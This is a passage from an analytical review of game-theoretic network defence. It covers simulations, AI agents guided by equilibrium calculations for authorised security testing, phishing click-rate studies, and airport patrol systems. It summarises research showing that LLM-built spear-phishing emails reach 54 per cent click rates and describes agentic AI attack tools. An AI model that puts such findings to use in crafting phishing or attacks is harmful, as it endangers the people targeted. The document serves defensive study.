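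The strategies come from the double oracle method described earlier. In CyGym, a program learns each new reply by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which choices that lead to good results become more likely. The program finds a good move for each device separately and then combines them, so it can miss attacks or defences that work only in combination. The replies are improvements but may not be the best possible, and the result is an approximate equilibrium.

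Lanier and Vorobeychik tested the method on a model of Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that US agencies say has compromised critical American infrastructure since at least mid-2021. The network had ten devices, and each game lasted 30 steps. At the start, the attacker already controlled a large share of the devices. An exploit that matched a device's software always worked, so the success probability of the basic game was in effect either 0 or 1. The attacker's average payoffs were:

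| Attack | Learned defence | No defence | Weekly scans and monthly resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1,328 | 1,274 | 840 |
| Random | 1,085 | 1,237 | 1,044 |
| None | 971 | 918 | 702 |

Of the attacks, the learned one does best against the learned defence, as expected near an equilibrium. But an attacker who does nothing still earns 971 from the devices already under control, and the learned attack earns only about a third more. A random attack earns more than the learned one against the fixed routine of scans and resets. This can happen because an equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, but not necessarily a good reply to other strategies.

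The fixed routine also hurts the attacker most, but the defender loses 442 by following it against the learned attack, compared with 15 for the learned defence and 38 for no defence. The game isn't zero-sum because defensive actions and lost work also reduce the defender's payoff. When Lanier and Vorobeychik raised the value of the work from 0.1 to 10 per unit, the defender scanned less often, and when defending reduced its payoff enough, it stopped defending.

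In further tests, the attacker had one zero-day exploit drawn at random from a list. When the number of vulnerable applications stayed constant, a longer list helped the defender because the exploit was less likely to work on any given device. When the number of flaws grew with the list, the attacker gained. Defenders did better when they knew which exploit was drawn, and this knowledge helped most when the list was short.

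For larger networks, Lanier and Vorobeychik added a program that picks out the few devices worth considering at each step. It scores each device from simple facts such as how many links it has, whether it is visible and whether the attacker owns it. It learns the scores by predicting rewards, so when a game goes well, the scores of the devices it picked go up. Considering only a few devices did not measurably lower the payoff. On a network of 1,000 devices, the average payoff was 138.7 when the program considered 3 devices at a time, 138.9 with 15 and 135.1 with 150.

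They also measured speed and memory use on networks of up to 20,000 devices, where several rival learning methods ran out of memory. They judged the quality of a solution by the two players' average payoff per device. Their method scored 0.140 on 1,000 devices, compared with 0.070 for the best alternative, and 0.010 on 10,000 devices, compared with 0.007.

The two sides' average payoff is a poor measure of how close the strategies are to an equilibrium. Lanier and Vorobeychik define the game as zero-sum, which would make this average always zero. The positive averages mean that the game they simulated was not zero-sum. In such a game, a higher average may mean only that the two sides have settled on strategies that benefit both, even if one could still gain by changing. On the 1,000-device network, the payoff levelled off after about three rounds of adding replies. The learning program had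 stopped finding improvements, but some may still have existed. A direct test would train a new opponent against each final strategy and measure how much that opponent gains.

### Equilibrium calculations as advice to AI agents

In all of these simulations, someone has to describe the network first. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, automate that step and use the resulting game to guide AI agents that test the security of computer systems. While an agent works, a language model reads its log and builds an attack graph from it. A second program computes the equilibrium of a version of Cut-the-Rope on that graph, and a short summary of the result goes into the agent's instructions. The cycle repeats as the agent collects more information about the system.

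The game uses a score in place of measured success probabilities. The score is based on how many messages, how much text and how much money the agent used to reach a vulnerability. On five exercises, the graphs had 6 to 15 nodes, and 70 to 90 per cent of those nodes also appeared in graphs drawn by human experts.

Across 44 runs of one test, the agent's success rate rose from 20.0 to 42.9 per cent, and the cost per success fell from $0.32 to $0.12. In the abstract, 20.0 per cent is the rate without the summary, but in the description of the method it is the rate with a summary that fixed rules wrote from the same equilibrium calculation. If the second description is right, the gain came from having a language model interpret the calculation, and the test doesn't show that the calculation itself helped.

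The numbers of successes are also small. Three successes in 15 runs and six in 14 would give exactly these percentages, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran contests in which teams of agents attack each other's systems while defending their own. A team with equilibrium advice, whose attacking and defending agents shared one graph, won 52.4 per cent of its matches and lost 28.6 per cent against agents without such guidance. In another contest, it won 55 per cent and lost 15 per cent against a team that also had equilibrium advice but whose two agents each used a separate graph. This suggests that sharing information between attack and defence matters. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, the company that makes the agent software they tested.

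## How far can a defender rely on the numbers?

To use one of these games on a real network, a defender has to estimate each node's value and the probability that an attack on it succeeds, and the attacker has to behave roughly as the theory assumes. Most of the numbers in the examples so far are invented, but phishing trials, laboratory experiments and the security agencies that have used such games provide better evidence for some of them.

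### Who sets the node values

In practice, experts supply the payoffs. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes how this was done for ARMOR, the Los Angeles airport system, and IRIS, the air marshals' system. For the airport, specialists supplied formulas that turn passenger numbers, the cost of buildings and the publicity an attacker would get into payoffs for each target. The air marshals had too many flights for this. In one test, 2,571 flights with four payoffs each would have required 10,284 entries. The officers instead rated attributes of flights, which took 114 entries, a number that would not have grown with more flights.

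A company with thousands of computers could rate types of data and types of machine in the same way. The shortcut gives every machine with the same attributes the same value, so it would miss a forgotten test server that holds a copy of the customer database.

The attacker's values are harder to find. Jain and colleagues say they would ideally get these values from the attackers, but since they can't, they rely on experts who have seen intelligence reports. Even an attacker who is caught may gain something, such as publicity.

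Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, argues that it is unrealistic to assume attackers and defenders value targets alike. For example, the Statue of Liberty's propaganda value may make it more attractive to attackers than the deaths and economic damage from an attack would suggest.

The four-node network, again with phishing everywhere, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the attacker wants publicity and would gain 25 from node C, perhaps because it runs the company's public website, although losing it costs the defender only 10. The two sides agree on the other nodes. A defender who knows this can commit to covering C just under half the time. C then remains the attacker's best target, and it is a cheap one for the defender to lose. The table gives the defender's loss per attack:

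| The defender plans for | Coverage of A, B, C, D | Loss if the attacker shares the defender's values | Loss if the attacker wants publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker with the defender's values | 0.54, 0.38, 0.08, 0 | 6.46 | 6.46 |
| An attacker who wants publicity | 0.36, 0.15, 0.49, 0 | 8.94 | 3.57 |

The first plan is safe because it holds the average damage to 6.46 whatever the attacker wants. The second plan cuts that loss by 2.9 if the attacker is a publicity-seeker but adds 2.5 if not, so it is better on average only if the defender thinks a publicity-seeker is more than 46 per cent likely. It also works only if the attacker can see the odds, since the plan has to draw the attack to C.

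Bier objects that earlier models had defenders concentrate on a few assets, whereas real decision makers want to hedge in case they have guessed wrong. Bier's model replaces a single guess at the attacker's values with a probability distribution. The attacker sees how the defender has divided the money and strikes one asset. The attacker knows which asset it prefers but the defender doesn't, so the attack looks random to the defender even though neither side randomises.

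In that model an asset can be too secure, because strengthening it sends more attacks to the others, and one of those may matter more to the defender. Bier concludes that a defender can do better by leaving a strong asset a little weaker, even when the money saved has no other use. Likewise, if the defender in the table's second plan covered C any more closely, the publicity-seeker would move to A or B, and the loss would jump from 3.57 to about 8.9.

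Bier's model leaves out hackers who attack the most secure systems for the challenge, and attackers who work out what the defender values by looking at where the protection is. For example, if a bank guards one unlabelled server much more closely than the rest, an intruder could infer that the server is valuable.

### How often phishing works

Park and Dagher gave phishing a success probability of 0.7 and social engineering 0.8. Measured rates are mostly much lower, and they vary widely.

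In the largest recent trial, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent 19,789 employees of a healthcare organisation one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. An email about an Outlook password got 1.8 per cent of recipients to click the link, and one about the vacation policy got 30.8 per cent. About 10 per cent clicked in a typical campaign, and 56 per cent clicked at least once over the eight months. Ucar, the founder of the security company Keepnet, reports lower median click rates from Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, 1.4 per cent in email simulations and 2 per cent in phone simulations.

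Phishing emails written for one person work better than generic ones. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searches the web for facts about a person and then writes and sends the email. Of the people who received these emails, 54 per cent clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing emails. Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54 per cent could be off by 20 points either way. The participants had also signed up to receive marketing emails for a study, which may have made them more likely to click. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails, and the more personal an email seemed, the less they suspected it. The study didn't measure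 clicks.

Clicking on a phishing link does not by itself give an attacker access, but roughly seven in ten people who click go on to take the harmful action. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), 26 per cent of employees clicked and 17 per cent went on to enter their data. The much larger *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) counted dangerous actions separately from clicks and found about 73 for every 100 clicks.

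These figures are for one email to one person, whereas the game needs the chance of getting into a node. An attacker who can enter through any of several employees has a much better chance than the click rate suggests. The table assumes that seven in ten clicks lead to a break-in and that employees decide independently:

| Source of the click rate | Share who click | Chance of a break-in per person | People needed for a 0.7 chance |
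|---|---|---|---|
| Median simulation in Verizon's survey | 1.4% | 1% | 123 |
| Typical campaign in the healthcare trial | 10% | 7% | 17 |
| Vacation-policy email in the same trial | 30.8% | 22% | 5 |
| Personalised AI email | 54% | 38% | 3 |

A success probability of 0.7 is therefore believable for a campaign against a node that many people can open, but too high for one that only two administrators can open. At 7 per cent per person, a campaign has a 0.14 probability of success against a node with two users and 0.77 against one with twenty. Park and Dagher use 0.7 for both kinds of node.

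The cost and the probability have to refer to the same kind of attempt. If an attempt is one email with a 7 per cent chance of success, a cost of 3 would make even the node worth 20 a losing target, and the model would predict no phishing. Sending one email takes little effort, so a cost of 3 makes sense only for a whole campaign.

The trials also have gaps. Ho and colleagues' simulated emails bypassed the filters that would have stopped some real ones. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) points out that ordinary click records don't show whether an employee who clicks repeatedly is easy to fool in general or has learned nothing from training. In the healthcare trial, trained employees clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. That is a relative reduction of about an eighth, close to the proportional fall from 0.7 to 0.6 assumed in the earlier example of staff training.

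Defenders have less evidence for software flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which many security teams use to decide what to patch first, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days, not the chance that an attempt will succeed. In the game, this estimate is closer to an attack probability, which the defender is supposed to calculate rather than use as an input.

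Breach statistics don't supply the success probability either. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that software flaws were the leading way into networks for the first time in the survey's 19 years, and Ucar puts their share at 31 per cent. Calculating the probability would also require the number of failed attempts, most of which go unrecorded.

If every estimated success probability is off by the same factor, the model still gives the right coverage. But its predicted loss will be wrong, and its conclusion about whether the defence deters the attacker may be wrong too.

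### Faster and cheaper attacks

Estimates also go out of date. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that a comparable rise in attacks had not yet appeared. Two months later, attacks had risen too. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) of attacks with "agentic" tools, in which AI programs search for weaknesses and exploit them. The tools use no new weaknesses, but they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn at once from failures and cost little. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, at least for now.

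idw's *Running with the Red Queen* (2026), a press release about research at the German centre CISPA, gives a striking figure for speed. The time from the disclosure of a flaw to an attack on it fell from about 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models have since solved the hardest practice network that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, and the NCSC responded by advising organisations to expose less to the internet.

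None of these sources gives a success probability per attempt, but they do show that the cost of an attempt is falling and the number of attempts is rising. If the cost drops from 3 to 0.3 on the four-node network, the defender can deter attacks only if their success probability is below about 0.03, instead of 0.325. More attempts also narrow the gap between nodes in the chance of a successful attack. Suppose an attempt works with probability 0.7 on one node and 0.35 on another. After five independent attempts on each, the chances of at least one success are 0.998 and 0.88. A defender who left the second node thinly covered because single attempts there usually fail would be relying on a difference that repeated attempts largely remove.

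In the game, noise helps the defender by raising the chance that protection stops an attack, which lets the defender spread protection over more nodes.

### What a wrong estimate costs

The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an AI tool can now find in minutes. Suppose such a key opens node C on the four-node network, raising the true success probability there to 1.0. The attacker knows this, but the defender still believes the probability is 0.7. An attack on C then causes damage of 10 if the node is unprotected, and the defender protects it only 8 per cent of the time. The expected loss is 10 × 0.923 = 9.23, up from 6.46.

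A defender who knew about the key would have moved cover to C and lost 7.5. So 1.04 of the increase comes from the key itself and 1.73 from the defender not knowing about it.

When the defender underestimates the expected damage at a node in the attack set, an informed attacker attacks that node, and the loss exceeds the defender's expectation by the same percentage as the true damage does, here 43 per cent. The same mistake at node A would also give a loss of 9.23, but the correct plan would have held it to 6.94, so the avoidable loss is larger there. At node D, which would stay outside the attack set, the mistake would not increase the loss.

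An attacker who shares the defender's mistake does less harm. If both sides believe 0.7 and play their old odds, the loss is 7.74.

Overestimating is cheaper in this example. If the defender believes 1.0 at C and the truth is 0.7, the loss is 7.5 instead of the 6.46 that was possible. A defender who can say only that the figure lies somewhere between 0.7 and 1.0 has several reasonable plans:

| Plan | Coverage of A, B, C | Loss if the truth is 0.7 | Loss if the truth is 1.0 |
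|---|---|---|---|
| Assume 0.7 | 0.54, 0.38, 0.08 | 6.46 | 9.23 |
| Assume 1.0 | 0.46, 0.29, 0.25 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Compromise | 0.49, 0.32, 0.19 | 7.11 | 8.15 |

Assuming the worst gives the defender the best guarantee. On any network, the defender can find this plan by using the highest believable success probability for each node in the ordinary formula. The compromise keeps the loss within 0.65 of the best possible in both cases, which suits a defender who doesn't want to give up much to guard against a danger that may not exist. The compromise is a poor choice if the attacker is likely to know more than the defender.

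The airport systems handle uncertainty about the attacker by defining several attacker types, each with its own payoffs and a probability set by the planners. Jain and colleagues' example has a 20 per cent chance of a well-financed, hard-core attacker and an 80 per cent chance of an amateur. The program looks for the coverage that does best on average when each type knows how likely each target is to be guarded and picks its own best target. If the police learn of a new kind of attacker, they can add a type or change the percentages. This moves the guesswork from the payoffs to the list of types and their probabilities, so the program still leaves out any kind of attacker that nobody thought of.

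### Do people play as the theory predicts?

In the theory of weakest-link networks, the attacker should strike at most one node if the larger force always wins, but every node if each side's chance of winning a node equals its share of the force there.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested both versions with 96 students. In each round, an attacker and a defender divided tokens over four targets, and neither got back what they spent. The defender earned 200 for keeping all four targets, while the attacker earned 40 or 80, depending on the treatment, for taking at least one. The students met a new opponent every round and changed roles halfway through each treatment.

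| Rule for winning a target | Behaviour | Predicted share of rounds (prize 40, prize 80) | Observed share (prize 40, prize 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger force wins | Attacker strikes at most one target | 100%, 100% | 89%, 81% |
| Larger force wins | Defender covers all four | 100%, 62.5% | 87%, 62% |
| Chance equals share of force | Attacker strikes all four | 100%, 100% | 24%, 32% |
| Chance equals share of force | Defender covers all four | 100%, 83% | 92%, 84% |

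The defenders behaved much as predicted under both rules, but the attackers did so only under the first. Under the second, they struck at most one target in more than half of the rounds, when they should have struck all four. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people find it natural to concentrate on one target because one success is enough to win. If so, the attackers may have matched the prediction under the first rule as much out of habit as by reasoning about equilibrium.

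Attackers lost little by striking all four targets, so a player who learned only from experience would have had little reason to stop. Kovenock and colleagues first excluded attackers who spent more than twice the predicted amount. Among the rest, when the prize was 40, striking one target earned 3.8 on average and striking all four earned 6.7. With everyone included, the averages were 2.8 and 3.1. When the prize was 80, attackers who struck one target did slightly better.

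Both sides also spent more than the theory predicts, by about 10 to 22 per cent under the first rule and by 21 to 47 per cent under the second. Overspending is common in experiments of this kind.

The experiment gives little evidence about whether one person can stay unpredictable. Kovenock and colleagues pooled all the players' choices, and because opponents changed every round, players could not learn each other's habits. A real intruder can learn an administrator's habits by watching them for months.

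Another test concerns the surprising rule that each player's odds of choosing a side depend only on the other player's payoffs. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by not matching. They then raised the first player's prize for matching on one side from 80 cents to 320. In theory that player should still choose each side half the time, but 96 per cent chose the side with the big prize. Many of their opponents anticipated this, and 84 per cent chose the other side.

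On a network, people who behave like this would attack valuable nodes more often than in equilibrium, and would guard a node more closely if losing it became more painful. The defender can easily avoid this guarding bias by having a computer draw placements at random. Attacking valuable nodes too often doesn't undermine the defender's guarantee.

The defender could sometimes do better than the equilibrium. If attackers on the four-node network struck A half the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent, a defender who always guarded A would lose 4.55 instead of the equilibrium 6.46. But once the attackers noticed, they would move to B and the loss would be 10.5. Jain and colleagues mention a laboratory test of ARMOR's schedules against human attackers. The schedules did very well, but methods that exploit people's predictable habits also looked promising.

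### Evidence from airports

The airport police began using ARMOR in August 2007, and by January 2009 they had inspected 285,589 vehicles at the checkpoints it scheduled. The air marshals began using IRIS on a limited scale in October 2009. Jain and colleagues give several kinds of evidence that the systems work.

Police checkpoints detected 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008. Jain and colleagues warn against reading much into this increase, because the number of checkpoints also changed. Drug offences are also a weak measure because the system was designed to stop terrorists.

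The new schedules also did better in computer simulations. With the payoffs from the real dog patrols, three dog teams placed by the program earned an average reward of 1.11, while six teams placed with equal odds earned −1.47. The simulated attacker always chose the best target given the patrol odds, so the comparison measures how much the method gains if the theory of the attacker is right, but doesn't test that theory.

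The strongest evidence for letting a machine randomise checkpoints may come from the schedules the police used to vary by hand. Jain and colleagues studied the records and found that no checkpoint was ever in the same place two days running. An attacker who noticed this could use a road that had a checkpoint the day before, knowing it would be clear. In the simulations, an attacker with simple methods for spotting patterns exploited schedules of this kind. The case for using a machine therefore doesn't depend on the payoffs being exact.

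Senior police officers praised the system. Jain and colleagues take the officers' choice not to alter its schedules as a sign of quality, but it may equally reflect convenience. The air marshals ran their own evaluation and expanded the use of IRIS to a pilot programme, but they didn't disclose the details.

Nobody ran a controlled trial, which would have meant switching between old and new schedules for six months to a year while keeping everything else the same. Jain and colleagues add that attackers respond to the security they have observed over time, so a defence that kept changing would provoke different behaviour from one that stayed in place. They also mention ethical concerns.

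Jain and colleagues list computer networks among the places where the method should apply, because a network also has unequal targets, too little protection and opponents who watch. But networks differ from airports in ways that give reason to doubt this. An airport has eight terminals that stay where they are, while a company may not have a full list of its own computers. An intruder who fails at one node can usually try the next a moment later, whereas a terrorist who fails at a checkpoint goes to prison. Breaking into one computer can also give access to others, which isn't true of terminals. Many digital defences are less scarce than police officers, since one software update can protect every computer that needs it without the defender having to choose among them. The game fits best where a resource is scarce, such as the time of the people who investigate alerts.

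One advantage of testing defenses on networks is that attacks are frequent. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 20,000 employees to different kinds of training and counted the results within months. A company with many similar offices could place honeypots according to the equilibrium probabilities in a randomly chosen half of them and by its usual method in the rest, then compare how soon it catches intruders in each group. But intruders might move from the better-defended offices to the others, as Bier's model predicts, which would make the comparison exaggerate the benefit.

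### A large simulation of critical infrastructure

Pal, Bluestein and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal and Deployable Gaming Operation to Defend IT/OT Networks*, combine theory with a much larger simulation than Park and Dagher's to study the networks that run power grids and factories. They reject models in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds, calling them highly idealised, and say there is no evidence that real attackers aim to maximise damage. In their own game both sides move at once, and the larger investment wins each node. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that the order of moves makes no difference on the basic network, so the criticism of defender-first models matters mainly for richer games.

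Based on Kovenock and Roberson's theory, Pal and colleagues advise building networks with fewer single points of failure and more spare components.

The simulation used 500-node networks shaped as random meshes, stars or trees. The attacker had 75 units to use and the defender 35. Both chose nodes either at random or by a measure of centrality, such as the number of links. The attacker first struck the most central 5 per cent of nodes, using 1 unit on each, then attacked the neighbours of captured nodes, using half a unit on each. A direct attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time on an undefended node and 10 per cent of the time on a node with one unit of defence. Pal and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times.

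Defending the central nodes beat random defence by about 20 per cent and no defence by up to 80 per cent. The shape of the network mattered more than the pairing of strategies. Trees resisted intrusion about 50 per cent better than the other shapes, and meshes did worst because they give an intruder many links to follow.

Much of the defender's advantage follows from the assumed numbers. An attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time against an undefended node and 10 per cent of the time against a defended one. The attacker's first wave hits 25 nodes, so with no defence 22.5 fall on average. If the defender ranks nodes the same way as the attacker and puts one unit on each of the top 35, all 25 are protected and an average of 2.5 fall. A defender who scatters 35 units at random protects fewer than two of the 25 on average, and about 21 fall. Pal and colleagues say they chose the 10 and 90 per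 cent without loss of generality, but a defence that let through half the attacks would give a much smaller advantage.

The simulation also doesn't test the theory, in which the attacker strikes one target at random and the larger investment always wins. The simulated attacker strikes 25 nodes in a fixed order, and chance decides the outcome. Neither side in the simulation plays an equilibrium strategy, and Pal and colleagues don't measure how much either could gain by changing strategy. They present the simulation as a complement to the theorem, to show what happens when the players follow the network's structure, and it can be useful for that.

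The theorem also covers only networks that can be built up from links in series and in parallel. Pal and colleagues argue that most sparse networks qualify because they seldom contain four nodes that are all directly linked to one another. But the condition also rules out networks containing four nodes with a separate route between each pair, even if some routes pass through other nodes. In a three-by-three grid, the centre and three of its neighbours are connected this way, although no three nodes in the grid are all directly linked. Sparse meshes with several loops often contain this pattern, so the theorem covers fewer real networks than Pal and colleagues claim.
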